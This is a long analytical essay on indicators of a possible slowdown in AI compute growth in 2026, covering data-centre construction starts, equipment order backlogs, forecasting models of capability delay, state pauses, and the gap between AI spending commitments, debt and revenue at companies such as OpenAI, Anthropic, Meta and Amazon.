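Once a building has a roof, Epoch AI assumes it will take 150 days to start operating, or longer if images show no cooling or power equipment by then. Analysts can also count a data centre's chillers and cooling towers to estimate how much power it can use, because nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat. The true cooling capacity can be half or twice the estimate, depending on fan speed, though Epoch AI's estimates were within a factor of 1.5 where it had another figure to compare them with. This is accurate enough to distinguish a 300 MW site from a gigawatt site, but not to detect a 20% cut in one company's plans.

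A data hall can have its cooling installed without its chips running. One 50 MW hall at the Vineland campus had a reported start date of October 2025, and drone images from March 2026 show its cooling equipment fully installed, but SynMax classed the hall as not operational after a thermal review.

Chip sales can move in the opposite direction from construction starts. US construction starts fell between the second and third quarters of 2026, while Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled in computing power, to 2 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate. This can happen because chips that ship today go into buildings that developers started a year or two ago. Chip sales also depend on product cycles. The number of TPUs shipped rose only about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a switch to more powerful chips.

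Memory and packaging output is a slightly earlier indicator than finished chip output, because chip designers need both before they can ship chips. Memory and packaging output is most informative when it is the bottleneck. If power or buildings become the bottleneck instead, memory makers can expand production without any increase in the amount of compute in operation.

### Construction starts in 2026

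Cleanview publishes the best current series on construction, based on its analysts' monthly review of new satellite images of US campuses. Developers started building 11.7 GW of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, the most on record, and 8.4 GW in the third, a fall of 28%. They started another 4.6 GW in October. If November and December match October, the fourth quarter will set a record of about 14 GW. Cleanview counts 58 GW under construction and 65 GW operating.

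The third-quarter fall came from developers starting fewer buildings, 65 compared with 96, while the average size rose from 122 MW to 129 MW. If starts were independent, the difference between two such quarters would have a standard deviation of about 13 buildings (the square root of 96 + 65), so a fall of 31 would be 2.4 standard deviations. But developers often begin several buildings on one campus, so starts aren't independent and the quarterly count is noisier. The fall is also measured from the highest quarter on record, and a record quarter is usually followed by a lower one.

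The total in gigawatts depends heavily on a few large buildings. Three of them, in West Virginia, Michigan and Texas, account for 1.6 GW of October's 4.6 GW. If work on those three had begun a month earlier, the third-quarter total would have reached 10 GW and the decline would have been 14%.

So the third quarter is weak evidence of a slowdown. The third-quarter figure was still 55% higher than a year earlier, and a single fall wouldn't trigger a rule that requires two in a row. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* describes a continuing boom. Trackers also sometimes record a false dip because reports of new starts arrive late. BloombergNEF gave this explanation for a 16% fall a year earlier.

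### What a plateau would look like

Developers started building 38 GW of capacity in the 12 months before Cleanview's analysis, twice as much as in the previous 12 months. If construction now levelled off at 40 GW a year, and each year's capacity opened as soon as it was started, the base of 65 GW would grow by 62% in the first year, 38% in the second and 28% in the third. The growth rate would fall every year even though construction held steady.

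Buildings open about two years after work starts. Cleanview's figures fit this delay, since developers started about 57 GW over the last two years and 58 GW is now under construction. If the delay holds, the 19 GW started in the first of those years would open over the next year, and the 38 GW started in the second would open the year after.

| | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
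| 40 GW opens every year from now | 65 GW | 105 GW | 145 GW | 185 GW | 225 GW |
| Growth | | 62% | 38% | 28% | 22% |
| Starts level off at 40 GW, with a two-year delay | 65 GW | 84 GW | 122 GW | 162 GW | 202 GW |
| Growth | | 29% | 45% | 33% | 25% |

With the delay, operating capacity grows faster in the second year than in the first, even though construction has already levelled off. A forecaster who watched only operating capacity would not see the turning point until year 3.

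These figures cover all data centres, including those that don't run AI, and they measure electrical power instead of compute. Newer chips do more calculations per watt. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's capacity rose 9.5-fold, from 0.2 GW to 1.9 GW, while Epoch AI estimates that its computing power rose about 17-fold. That implies a gain of about a third each year from better chips. If the same gain applied everywhere, 40 GW of new data centres would hold about 1.3 times as much compute as 40 GW built a year earlier. New compute currently grows 2.5× a year, so a plateau in power would still slow growth sharply.

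### Order books and double ordering

Siemens Energy and GE Vernova, which make gas turbines, have reported record order backlogs during the AI boom. A large backlog can overstate future growth, because customers who expect a shortage have a reason to order the same thing from two suppliers and cancel whichever would arrive later. Telecoms companies did this in the dot-com boom, and Cisco, which made their network equipment, wrote off about $2.2 billion of inventory in 2001 after demand collapsed.

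Suppose data-centre developers need 100 turbines and the industry can make 40 a year. If developers order each turbine from two manufacturers, the order books show 200 turbines, or five years of work, which is twice the real backlog. In the first year, manufacturers deliver 40 turbines and developers cancel the 40 duplicate orders, leaving 120 on the books. By the end of the second year, 40 orders are left, of which 20 are real, so the work runs out halfway through the third year.

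Double ordering also exaggerates turning points. When delivery times lengthen, customers order earlier and from more suppliers, which lengthens them further. When delivery times shorten, customers have less reason to hold a place in the queue, so they cancel their duplicate orders, and total orders fall much faster than the need for equipment.

Suppliers rarely publish cancellations, but a forecaster can estimate them:

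cancellations = opening backlog + new orders − deliveries − closing backlog

A supplier that begins the quarter with 100 orders, takes 30 more, delivers 20 and ends with 95 has lost 15. Changes in prices and exchange rates distort the result when the backlog is in dollars, so units or megawatts are better where suppliers publish them.

Cancellations rise both when customers drop duplicate orders and when demand falls. Deliveries help distinguish the two. Customers who drop duplicates still take delivery from another supplier, so factories stay busy. When demand falls, customers cancel without a replacement, give up their deposits and may try to sell their place in the queue. It also helps to check whether the companies that cancelled are still going ahead with construction.

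Data on cancelled construction projects have the same problem. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) cites figures from the research firm Relae showing that developers stopped sixteen US data-centre projects in the third quarter of 2026, double the earlier number. The article values the projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024 at $271 million, probably a slip for billion, because Epoch AI estimates that a single gigawatt of server power costs about $44 billion. A count of projects also doesn't show whether anyone else took over the capacity, as Microsoft did next to Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, after OpenAI dropped its plan to expand there.

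### Do larger projects slow compute growth?

Even if every order is real, compute growth could slow because larger projects take longer. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute stock adds about a year to its lead time, the time between planning a new AI model and deploying it. In its account, investors don't know how much a larger model will earn, so they are unlikely to fund a thousandfold expansion at once. They fund a smaller step and wait to see the returns before deciding on the next. Each step needs larger facilities than the last, so the wait gets longer each time.

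| What limits the next step | Compute investment | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

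Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2× a year. At that rate OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this until around 2035. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, so adding one year per tenfold increase would delay the cluster by only two years. The delay reaches five years because Epoch AI lets the waits accumulate as the stock of compute grows.

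The one-year estimate is uncertain. Much of the increase in the table comes from the new chip factory, and the lead time rises by only six months to a year between $3 billion and $30 billion. Epoch AI itself considers it plausible that each tenfold increase adds as little as four months.

SynMax's data on 138 US projects due to open in 2025 also count against the argument. Large campuses took no longer to build than small ones, and the median build was five months shorter than in earlier data. However, large campuses made up 94% of the sample, which leaves few small projects for comparison. SynMax also measured construction from land clearing, which excludes the wait for power. Projects can also be built faster and still miss their deadlines. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports a Financial Times analysis, also based on SynMax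 data, which forecasts that major projects will miss their dates by more than three months.

The most doubtful premise is that investors wait for one step to pay off before they fund the next. In April 2026, only half of Abilene's planned 1.2 GW was running, but work had already begun at all six of the other Stargate sites. If companies overlap their projects in this way, longer lead times delay compute without slowing its growth. OpenAI's growth so far supports this objection. Its computing power grew faster in 2025 than in 2024, and it planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

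Compute growth may still slow somewhat. OpenAI's internal forecast was for "low double-digit" gigawatts of power capacity in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that if this means 12 GW at the end of the year, OpenAI's capacity would grow 2.5× a year, down from about 3×.

### Training compute can outrun the stock

Laboratories can keep increasing training compute for a while after growth in their total stock of compute slows, because they divide that stock between training, experiments and serving users and can give training a larger share. Epoch AI expected this to sustain growth of 5× a year in training compute for one or two years after growth in the stock slowed.

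Suppose the largest training run uses 10% of a laboratory's research compute, and that research compute grows 2.5× a year. To keep training compute growing 5× a year, the laboratory has to double the share every year, from 10% to 20%, 40% and then 80%. An 80% share would leave very little for the experiments that improve algorithms, so the laboratory would probably have to stop raising the share after about two years. Growth in training compute would then slow abruptly, long after growth in the stock of compute had slowed.

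A forecaster who knew the training share could anticipate this, but laboratories don't publish it regularly. The little evidence available suggests that the share moved in the opposite direction at OpenAI, where research and training used about half of compute in 2025, a smaller share than in 2024, because serving users took more.

Training compute is also hard to observe. Epoch AI has limited data on closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, from early 2025 onward. In mid-2026 it still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If the largest run had grown 5× in a year, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations by July 2026. The lack of a larger known run could mean that growth in training compute has slowed or that companies have stopped disclosing it, and the public data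 aren't enough to tell which.

Data-centre sizes show how large a training run was possible. The largest site in the same Epoch AI summary had the equivalent of 700,000 H100s. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second per chip and 30% utilisation, it could perform about 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in two months, so the run that the trend predicts would have taken between four and five months there. The hardware was large enough for the trend to continue, but this doesn't show that any company used it for such a run.

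### How much would slower compute growth delay AI?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, convert a slowdown in compute into a delay in capability, measured by METR's time horizon. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup>E<sup>λ</sup>

Here Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute laboratories use for experiments. In the first equation, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. In the second, more experiment compute improves algorithms faster, by an amount that depends on λ, while a larger β makes new ideas harder to find as algorithms improve.

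If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments keep fixed shares of research compute, which gives

growth of Y = ε(1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

where ε is the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more training compute. Between 2018 and 2025, OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon both grew at roughly constant rates, which in this model means that ε was constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

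Whitfill and colleagues tested whether ε is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Algorithms are nearly the same within a family, so if ε is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its training compute. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider two families decisive evidence.

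The forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 projections of its spending on compute, which follows the past trend closely until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. On this path, models would reach a one-month time horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At an 80% success rate, they would reach it seven years later than on the old trend.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them takes place after it begins. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 7 months until 2028 and every 14 months afterwards. A milestone two doublings away in 2028 would arrive 14 months late, and one ten doublings away would arrive almost six years late.

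The delays are longer if returns to compute are diminishing, as the flattening for the largest models suggests. In that version of the model, a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two. Including human researchers makes less difference. If their number keeps growing at the recent rate, halving compute growth reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

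The model's main weakness is that it rules out a large acceleration from AI systems that do AI research, because it treats experimental compute as the only limit on algorithmic progress. Under that assumption, a million automated researchers would make no difference without more compute. The assumption of constant growth is also doubtful, since Epoch AI's test found that growth in the time horizon accelerated in late 2024. If compute growth didn't accelerate at the same time, the ratio between the two growth rates isn't fixed. Data from a period when both grew steadily also can't show what would happen if one slowed. The forecast is useful for estimating how much a compute slowdown could matter, but its dates depend heavily on the model.

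### Pauses by states and laboratories

Construction and order data can't predict political decisions. After the November 2026 elections, nine US states had a governor or governor-elect who had promised or already imposed a pause on data centres. Those states hold 41% of planned US capacity, by Cleanview's count. Most of the pledges affect projects that haven't started, so monthly construction starts should be among the first data to show an effect.

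If starts follow the same geographical pattern as plans, a complete one-year halt in those states would cut starts from 40 GW to about 24 GW. The real effect would probably be smaller, because some governors may not keep their promises and some developers would move to other states. Pauses that took effect in 2027 would mostly reduce capacity opening in 2029.

Developers who expect a pause also have a reason to start early. This could explain part of October's high figure, although Cleanview's data don't show why developers started when they did. If some did start early to avoid a pause, their projects would otherwise have been counted in later months, so averaging the periods before and after the pause began would give a better estimate of the trend.

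Laboratories can also stop training while construction continues. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that in August 2026 it paused some of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on safety grounds and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. By then the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX all favoured slower AI development, according to PetaPixel's *Before and After Photos Show Data Centers Furiously Popping Up Across America* (2026), which also includes satellite pictures of the continuing construction.

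The effect of a short pause is too small to detect in the capability data. At 14 ECI points a year, two weeks of lost progress is about half a point, less than half the usual scatter around the trend line. Three months of lost progress would be 3.5 points, which should be visible. But new chips would keep arriving during the pause, and a laboratory that resumed training could use them to catch up. Capability would then drop below the trend temporarily, but the trend's slope would not change. A pause would slow compute growth only if it lasted long enough for laboratories to sign fewer contracts for new capacity.

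## The gap between spending commitments and revenue

Companies also sign fewer contracts when they run short of money. They have to commit to data centres and chips one to three years before the capacity is ready, so they rely on forecasts of demand. If the revenue is late, they pay their bills from cash reserves and then from borrowing. They can keep building as long as lenders believe the revenue is coming.

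Suppose a cloud company earns $50 billion a year after running costs, spends $80 billion on new capacity and borrows $30 billion to cover the difference. If lenders refuse, it has to cut its spending by 38%, even though its customers are using more computing power than ever. Its suppliers lose those orders at once. Usage can keep growing for another year or two as data centres already under construction open.

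According to SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (2026), a bust can happen even if AI doesn't fail, as long as capacity grows faster than the revenue it earns and financiers stop covering the difference.

The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, already rely more on debt. They issued about $17 billion of bonds in 2024, $109 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* (2026). The $194 billion is more than half of their capital expenditure over six months at the 2026 rate, although some of the bonds may have replaced older debt.

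### How binding is a commitment?

Published totals often mix promises that a company can drop for free with money it has already paid.

| Commitment | Cost of backing out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | None | OpenAI's Stargate programme when it was only a plan |
| Letter of intent | Little or none | 2 GW of planned leases that Microsoft dropped |
| Cancellable contract | Payments during the notice period | Anthropic's $45 billion deal with SpaceX |
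| Take-or-pay contract | The full price, even if the buyer doesn't use the capacity | Over $450 billion of Meta's contracts |
| Paid capital expenditure | Everything except the resale value | Meta's $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |

The SpaceX deal shows how much the type of contract matters. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. The firm commitment is therefore about $3.75 billion, or 8% of the total payable over the full term.

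Cancelled letters of intent are weak evidence of a slowdown. Capacity Media's *Microsoft cancels AI data centre leases amid oversupply concerns* describes how Microsoft let more than a gigawatt of preliminary agreements expire in early 2025. This looked ominous because nearly all such agreements had previously become leases. But The Decoder's *Microsoft downshifts on data centers* cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that the 2 GW in the headlines consisted entirely of non-binding letters. Microsoft also froze 1.5 GW of its own construction. OpenAI, whose growth had driven Microsoft's plans, moved much of its work to Oracle and other suppliers, and the industry's spending kept rising, so the cancellations do not appear to have signalled an industry-wide slowdown.

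A take-or-pay contract protects the seller only if the buyer can pay. OpenAI has agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years, starting in 2027. That averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's current annual revenue. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would probably have to renegotiate.

### Counting the same dollar twice

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory. The laboratory spends the money on a cloud contract, and the cloud company uses the payment to buy chips from the same chipmaker. The investment, contract and chip order total $30 billion, but there is only $10 billion of equipment, and no customer outside the industry has paid for anything.

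Several real arrangements are similar. The Business Times reports that Nvidia has invested $30 billion in OpenAI and guaranteed up to $105 billion of leases on a campus that will house Nvidia chips for OpenAI. Nvidia also owns part of CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia chips and rents them out, and has agreed to buy any capacity that CoreWeave can't sell. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from capefearadvisors, Amazon has given Anthropic a credit facility that opens as Amazon delivers computing power. Anthropic may therefore be able to pay Amazon with money borrowed from Amazon.

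Supplier financing makes suppliers' sales a worse leading indicator, because suppliers can support their own orders after other lenders have stopped. It also concentrates losses, because if an AI laboratory fails, the chipmaker that financed it loses its investment and future sales and has to pay out on its guarantees at the same time. Such financing can still be sound, since a chipmaker may understand demand better than a bank does.

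A forecaster can avoid double counting by recording equipment once, when its owner pays for it, and revenue once, when a customer outside the AI industry pays. Contracted future spending also needs to be counted only once. Oracle's reported $638 billion of contracted future revenue and OpenAI's computing commitments, estimated at $600 billion to $665 billion, both include the same $300 billion contract.

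### What the equipment has to earn

To see how much revenue the spending requires, treat the equipment like a loan that its owner repays in equal yearly amounts:

annual charge = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)<sup>−n</sup>)

Here K is the cost of the equipment, r the required return and n its useful life in years. With a 12% return and a five-year life, the fraction is 0.12 / (1 − 0.567), or 0.277. So $1 trillion of equipment has to earn about $277 billion a year, on top of the cost of power and staff.

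| Assumptions | Annual charge on $1 trillion |
|---|---|
| 8% return, five-year life | $250 billion |
| 12% return, five-year life | $277 billion |
| 18% return, five-year life | $320 billion |
| 12% return, five-year life, idle for the first year | $369 billion |
| 12% return, three-year life | $416 billion |

The Business Times gives two to five years as the period in which an AI chip may earn back its cost, and this range in useful life affects the charge far more than any likely change in interest rates. Chips that wait a year for a building or a grid connection also have to earn a third more in each remaining year.

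The research firm Gartner expects AI providers to spend close to $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026. On 14 October it estimated that data-centre owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030 to cover announced spending, financing costs and a 12% return. It forecast revenue of at most $3.6 trillion and warned that owners might have to write off more than $3.5 trillion, according to IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026).

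The $4.9 trillion difference probably overstates the shortfall. Gartner expects spending to total $7.5 trillion between 2025 and 2030, with close to $2 trillion of that in the last year, according to UA.News' *Gartner forecasts $4.9 trillion AI investment gap by 2030* (2026). That total is nearly 90% of the $8.5 trillion, so Gartner seems to require that revenue up to 2030 repay almost everything bought by then, including chips only a few months old.

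We can instead apply the annual charge above to each year's purchases. If spending rises steadily to $2 trillion in 2030, the charges due by the end of that year come to about $4.8 trillion, still $1.2 trillion more than the revenue forecast. Power and staff costs would widen the gap, but buildings last much longer than chips, which would narrow it.

Gartner's forecasts also change quickly. In the summer of 2026 it raised its estimate of data-centre spending in 2030 by 58% in one quarterly update, according to the Software Strategies Blog. A higher spending forecast widens the gap even if the revenue outlook stays the same. In June, Gartner (2026) predicted that neoclouds, the smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, would win 20% of a $267 billion market by 2030. In October it predicted that over 80% of them would stop operating independently by then. Both could happen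 if a few large neoclouds survive, but Gartner's emphasis changed sharply between the two forecasts.

### Ratios to track

The simplest ratio is a year's AI revenue divided by the same year's capital expenditure. It will look low in any rapid expansion, because this year's revenue comes from equipment that companies bought earlier. Suppose each purchase earns the 12% return over five years, starting the year after purchase. The ratio is then 0.27 if spending doubles every year, 0.48 if it grows 50% a year, and 1.39 if it is flat.

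Microsoft and Amazon report combined AI revenue of $60 billion to $70 billion a year, against about $400 billion of capital expenditure in 2026. The ratio of revenue to spending is between 0.15 and 0.18, which is too low even for companies whose spending doubles every year. The comparison is somewhat unfair because part of the spending is for warehouses and ordinary cloud services, and AI also increases revenue that the companies don't label as AI. The change in the ratio over time is more informative than its level. But the ratio also rises when spending slows, so an apparent improvement could mark the turning point.

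The ratio of commitments to revenue shows how much growth a company has promised to pay for. In the table, annualised revenue is third-quarter revenue times four for Anthropic and Meta, and the company's own September figure for OpenAI.

| Company | Commitments | Annualised revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $600–665 billion | About $50 billion | 12–13 |
| Anthropic | $518 billion | $67 billion | 8 |
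| Meta | $825 billion | $258 billion | 3 |

These commitments run for different periods and aren't equally binding, so the ratios are better for following one company over time than for ranking companies.

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital expenditure. When it turns negative, the company has to use reserves or raise money. Alphabet reported its first negative quarter in July 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta cash flow craters as Zuckerberg doubles down on AI spending* (2026). Meta's free cash flow was $784 million in the same quarter, its lowest since late 2022. Around that earlier low, Meta cancelled several data-centre leases, and its capital expenditure fell from about $32 billion in 2022 to $28 billion in 2023. This is one case in which low free cash flow signalled a spending cut, but at a single company rather than across the industry.

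The price of insuring a company's debt shows how lenders see the risk. A credit default swap (CDS) pays out if the company defaults, and its price, or spread, is a yearly percentage of the insured debt. A rough conversion is

yearly chance of default = spread / (1 − share of the debt that lenders would recover)

If lenders would recover 40% of their money in a default, CoreWeave's spread of 11% in October 2026 implies an 18% chance of default each year, or 60% over five years. Oracle's 3.43% implies about 25% over five years, and Meta's 1.24% about 10%. These figures are higher than the true probabilities, because sellers of default insurance want a profit for taking the risk. Spreads can also rise because lenders holding more AI debt buy more insurance, even if they haven't become more pessimistic.

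Rental prices for AI chips come closest to measuring scarcity directly. Rents should fall if chips are plentiful, but they could also fall because better chips have arrived. SiliconANGLE considers falling rents together with falling utilisation the clearest sign of a surplus.

The available evidence points to scarcity. In September 2026 Oracle reported that it was renewing contracts for four-year-old chips at 20% above the original prices, according to *Microsoft* (2026), an article in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. But this is a seller's account of its own prices, and it covers only customers who renewed, which excludes Microsoft, which had rented older Nvidia chips from Oracle and chose not to renew.

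### How much the laboratories earn

Anthropic's IPO prospectus, published in late October 2026, has the most detailed figures for any independent AI laboratory. Revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, of which $11.6 billion came in the second quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in that quarter.

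Anthropic's net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion, but this is a poor guide to the business because about $72.4 billion of it was a non-cash loss. That part came from a rise in the value of notes and similar instruments that investors can convert into shares.

Anthropic's computing bill fell from about 160% of revenue in 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026. The bill itself grew, from $7.33 billion in all of 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026.

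The prospectus also lists $518 billion of obligations for cloud services, computing and infrastructure. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic will spend this in the coming year, whereas Reuters reports "in coming years". Reuters must be right, because $518 billion is about 29 times Anthropic's current annual spending on computing.

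Anthropic's customers can leave much more easily than Anthropic can get out of its spending commitments. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, and many of the largest have no long-term contract. If these customers cut their spending, Anthropic's revenue could fall within months while many of its commitments remained.

Anthropic's revenue growth may already have slowed. Revenue grew about 140% in the second quarter and 45% in the third, to $16.8 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Gartner Warns $3.5 Trillion AI Investments In Jeopardy*. Most of the third-quarter increase seems to have come early in the quarter. Annualised revenue passed $65 billion in July, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). If July's revenue was a twelfth of that, or $5.4 billion, August and September averaged $5.7 billion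 a month.

This calculation is fragile, because companies often calculate annualised revenue from their best recent weeks. Slower growth could also mean that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers. But revenue would have to grow more than 10% a month in the fourth quarter to reach the $100 billion that Reuters' sources expected by the end of the year.

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, and reports of its revenue conflicted. In late September several outlets put its annualised revenue near $70 billion. On 8 October the Financial Times reported almost $50 billion, and both Reuters and Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Nears $50 Billion, Less Than Reported* (2026) confirmed this from their own sources.

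The two figures mostly reflect different accounting. Anthropic counts the full value of sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, but OpenAI doesn't. According to Reuters, the higher figure was an attempt to calculate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method. Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* instead attributes it to investors applying 70% growth to an earlier estimate of $40 billion, which would give the $68 billion that CNBC reported. Under either explanation, OpenAI's sales didn't fall by $20 billion.

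The lower figure is the right one to compare with OpenAI's commitments, because it is closer to what OpenAI receives. The choice of method matters a great deal for comparisons with Anthropic. Sales through cloud companies made up half of Anthropic's revenue last year, and it pays those companies about 16% of what it earns from them. Deducting these fees would reduce Anthropic's $65 billion to about $60 billion, while leaving out the sales would reduce it to about $33 billion.

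OpenAI's quarterly accounts will help show whether its annualised revenue rose from just over $40 billion in August to almost $50 billion in September. If it did, third-quarter revenue should be around $10 billion, up from $6.7 billion in the second quarter.

### October and November 2026

Credit investors lost confidence in the neoclouds first. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds fell to distressed prices on 14 October, the day of Gartner's warning, and its shares fell by up to 17%, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Stocks Tumble* (2026). By 23 October, the yield on its notes due in 2031 and 2032 had passed 15%, and CDS spreads for Meta, Nvidia and Oracle had reached record highs, according to a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva. The 2031 notes yielded almost 18% on 25 November, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*.

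A company that pays 18% to borrow can't profit from equipment that returns 12%. CoreWeave can still borrow more cheaply by pledging its chips as security, and its chief executive, Mike Intrator, insists that its contracts more than cover its debts. Those contracts help only if CoreWeave opens the data centres on time and its customers pay.

Meta is under much less pressure. In its results of 21 October, Meta (2026) reported $32.8 billion of operating cash flow and $34.9 billion of capital expenditure, which left free cash flow at −$2.1 billion, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier. Meta also held $82 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover a quarterly shortfall of that size for nearly ten years.

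The shortfall is likely to grow, however. According to Entrepreneur's *Meta's Stock Just Took an Unexpexted Hit* (2026), analysts in the summer expected Meta to burn more than $20 billion in 2027 if it spent $174 billion, and the highest spending estimate was $280 billion. With the same operating cash flow, spending $280 billion would imply a shortfall of more than $125 billion, well above Meta's reserves. Meta is creating a new class of shares in January 2027, partly to raise capital. Its contracts limit how quickly it could cut spending, since more than $450 billion of the $825 billion is take-or-pay.

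Amazon's free cash flow over twelve months fell from −$7.6 billion in June to −$42.4 billion in September, according to advertising.gr's *Amazon* (2026). Its quarterly interest costs more than tripled in a year to $1.7 billion, as Exame's *Amazon tem margem recorde e AWS acelera, mas lucro decepciona* (2026) reports, but its operating income was over 16 times as large.

On 6 November Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was turning off AI computing it rented from Oracle, after declining to renew a 2023 contract. The older chips no longer met Microsoft's needs, according to CNA's *Microsoft is winding down Oracle deal to rent AI cloud capacity*. This is weak evidence of falling demand. Microsoft's commitments to neoclouds rose from $60 billion to $80 billion over the previous year, even as it left projects it considered risky, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft выходит из соглашения с Oracle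 по аренде вычислительных мощностей*.

A change in OpenAI's plans could matter more. According to a market commentary on Freedom Bunker, the Wall Street Journal reported in the same week that OpenAI was discussing revisions to its 2027 capacity plans. The commentary doesn't give the size or direction of the change. If OpenAI ended 2027 with 9 GW instead of the 12 GW that Epoch AI assumed, its capacity would grow about 1.9× that year instead of 2.5×.

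Besides revenue, investors in these markets worried that interest rates might rise and that governments might restrict data centres, which the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections had made more likely. Either worry could have led them to mark down the same companies without changing their view of AI demand.

By late November, the strain hadn't yet reduced equipment orders. Dell, a large maker of AI servers, raised its revenue forecast for the third time that year, although its shares had roughly halved since 14 October. If the mechanism described here is operating, server makers' forecasts should be among the next figures to weaken.

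### Can revenue catch up?

Amazon has the strongest evidence that new revenue can cover the annual charge on equipment. Revenue at its cloud business, AWS, grew 39% in the year to the third quarter, the fastest rate in nearly five years, according to Amazon (2026). That added about $52 billion in annualized revenue. Amazon's net capital expenditure over the previous twelve-month period was $116 billion, and an annual charge of 27.7% on that comes to $32 billion. The new revenue covered this charge and left $20 billion for power, staff and profit.

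Amazon spent $211 billion in the latest twelve months, so AWS has to add at least $58 billion in revenue next year. Amazon projects growth of over 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would add about $74 billion in the first year. The margin is thinner than before, and some of the spending only replaces old equipment. But if the projection is right, Amazon's free cash flow is negative mostly because the spending comes before the revenue it produces.

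Analysts disagree about whether capacity is still scarce. Hargreaves Lansdown's *Amazon (Q3 Results)* reports that demand at Amazon exceeds capacity and that the backlog comes from a wide range of customers. Gartner's chief forecaster, John Lovelock, told CNBC that there was already more computing capacity than demand, partly because companies give so much of it away. Oracle's rising renewal prices are more consistent with scarcity. Both views could be partly right, since free use keeps chips busy without helping to pay for them.

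J.P. Morgan expects AI capital expenditure to almost double to nearly $1.4 trillion in 2027 and growth to slow materially only from 2028, CNA reported on 23 November. Higher component prices account for some of the increase. SiliconANGLE sees the greatest risk of a bust in 2028 and 2029, because shortages of memory, packaging and power will probably hide any surplus until then. Under these forecasts, spending could grow strongly for a year or more after the credit strain began, so continued spending in 2027 wouldn't show that the strain was a false warning.

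### Railways and telecoms

British railways in the 1840s and US telecoms in the late 1990s are the usual precedents for a bust.

| | British railways | US telecoms |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between commitments and revenue becomes large | 1845 | About 1998 |
| Share prices peak | Summer 1845 | March 2000 |
| Construction or equipment spending peaks | 1847 | 2000 |
| Usage afterwards | Passenger numbers roughly doubled between 1845 and 1850 | Internet traffic kept roughly doubling every year |

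In 1846 Parliament authorised new railway lines with about £130 million of capital, when existing railways earned less than £8 million a year. Share prices had already been falling for months, but spending continued to rise because investors had bought partly paid shares, for which they paid a small deposit and the company could demand the rest later. Much like take-or-pay contracts, these demands kept construction going for about two years after share prices peaked, and they drained investors' savings. Passenger numbers grew throughout, but the network grew faster, so revenue per mile fell.

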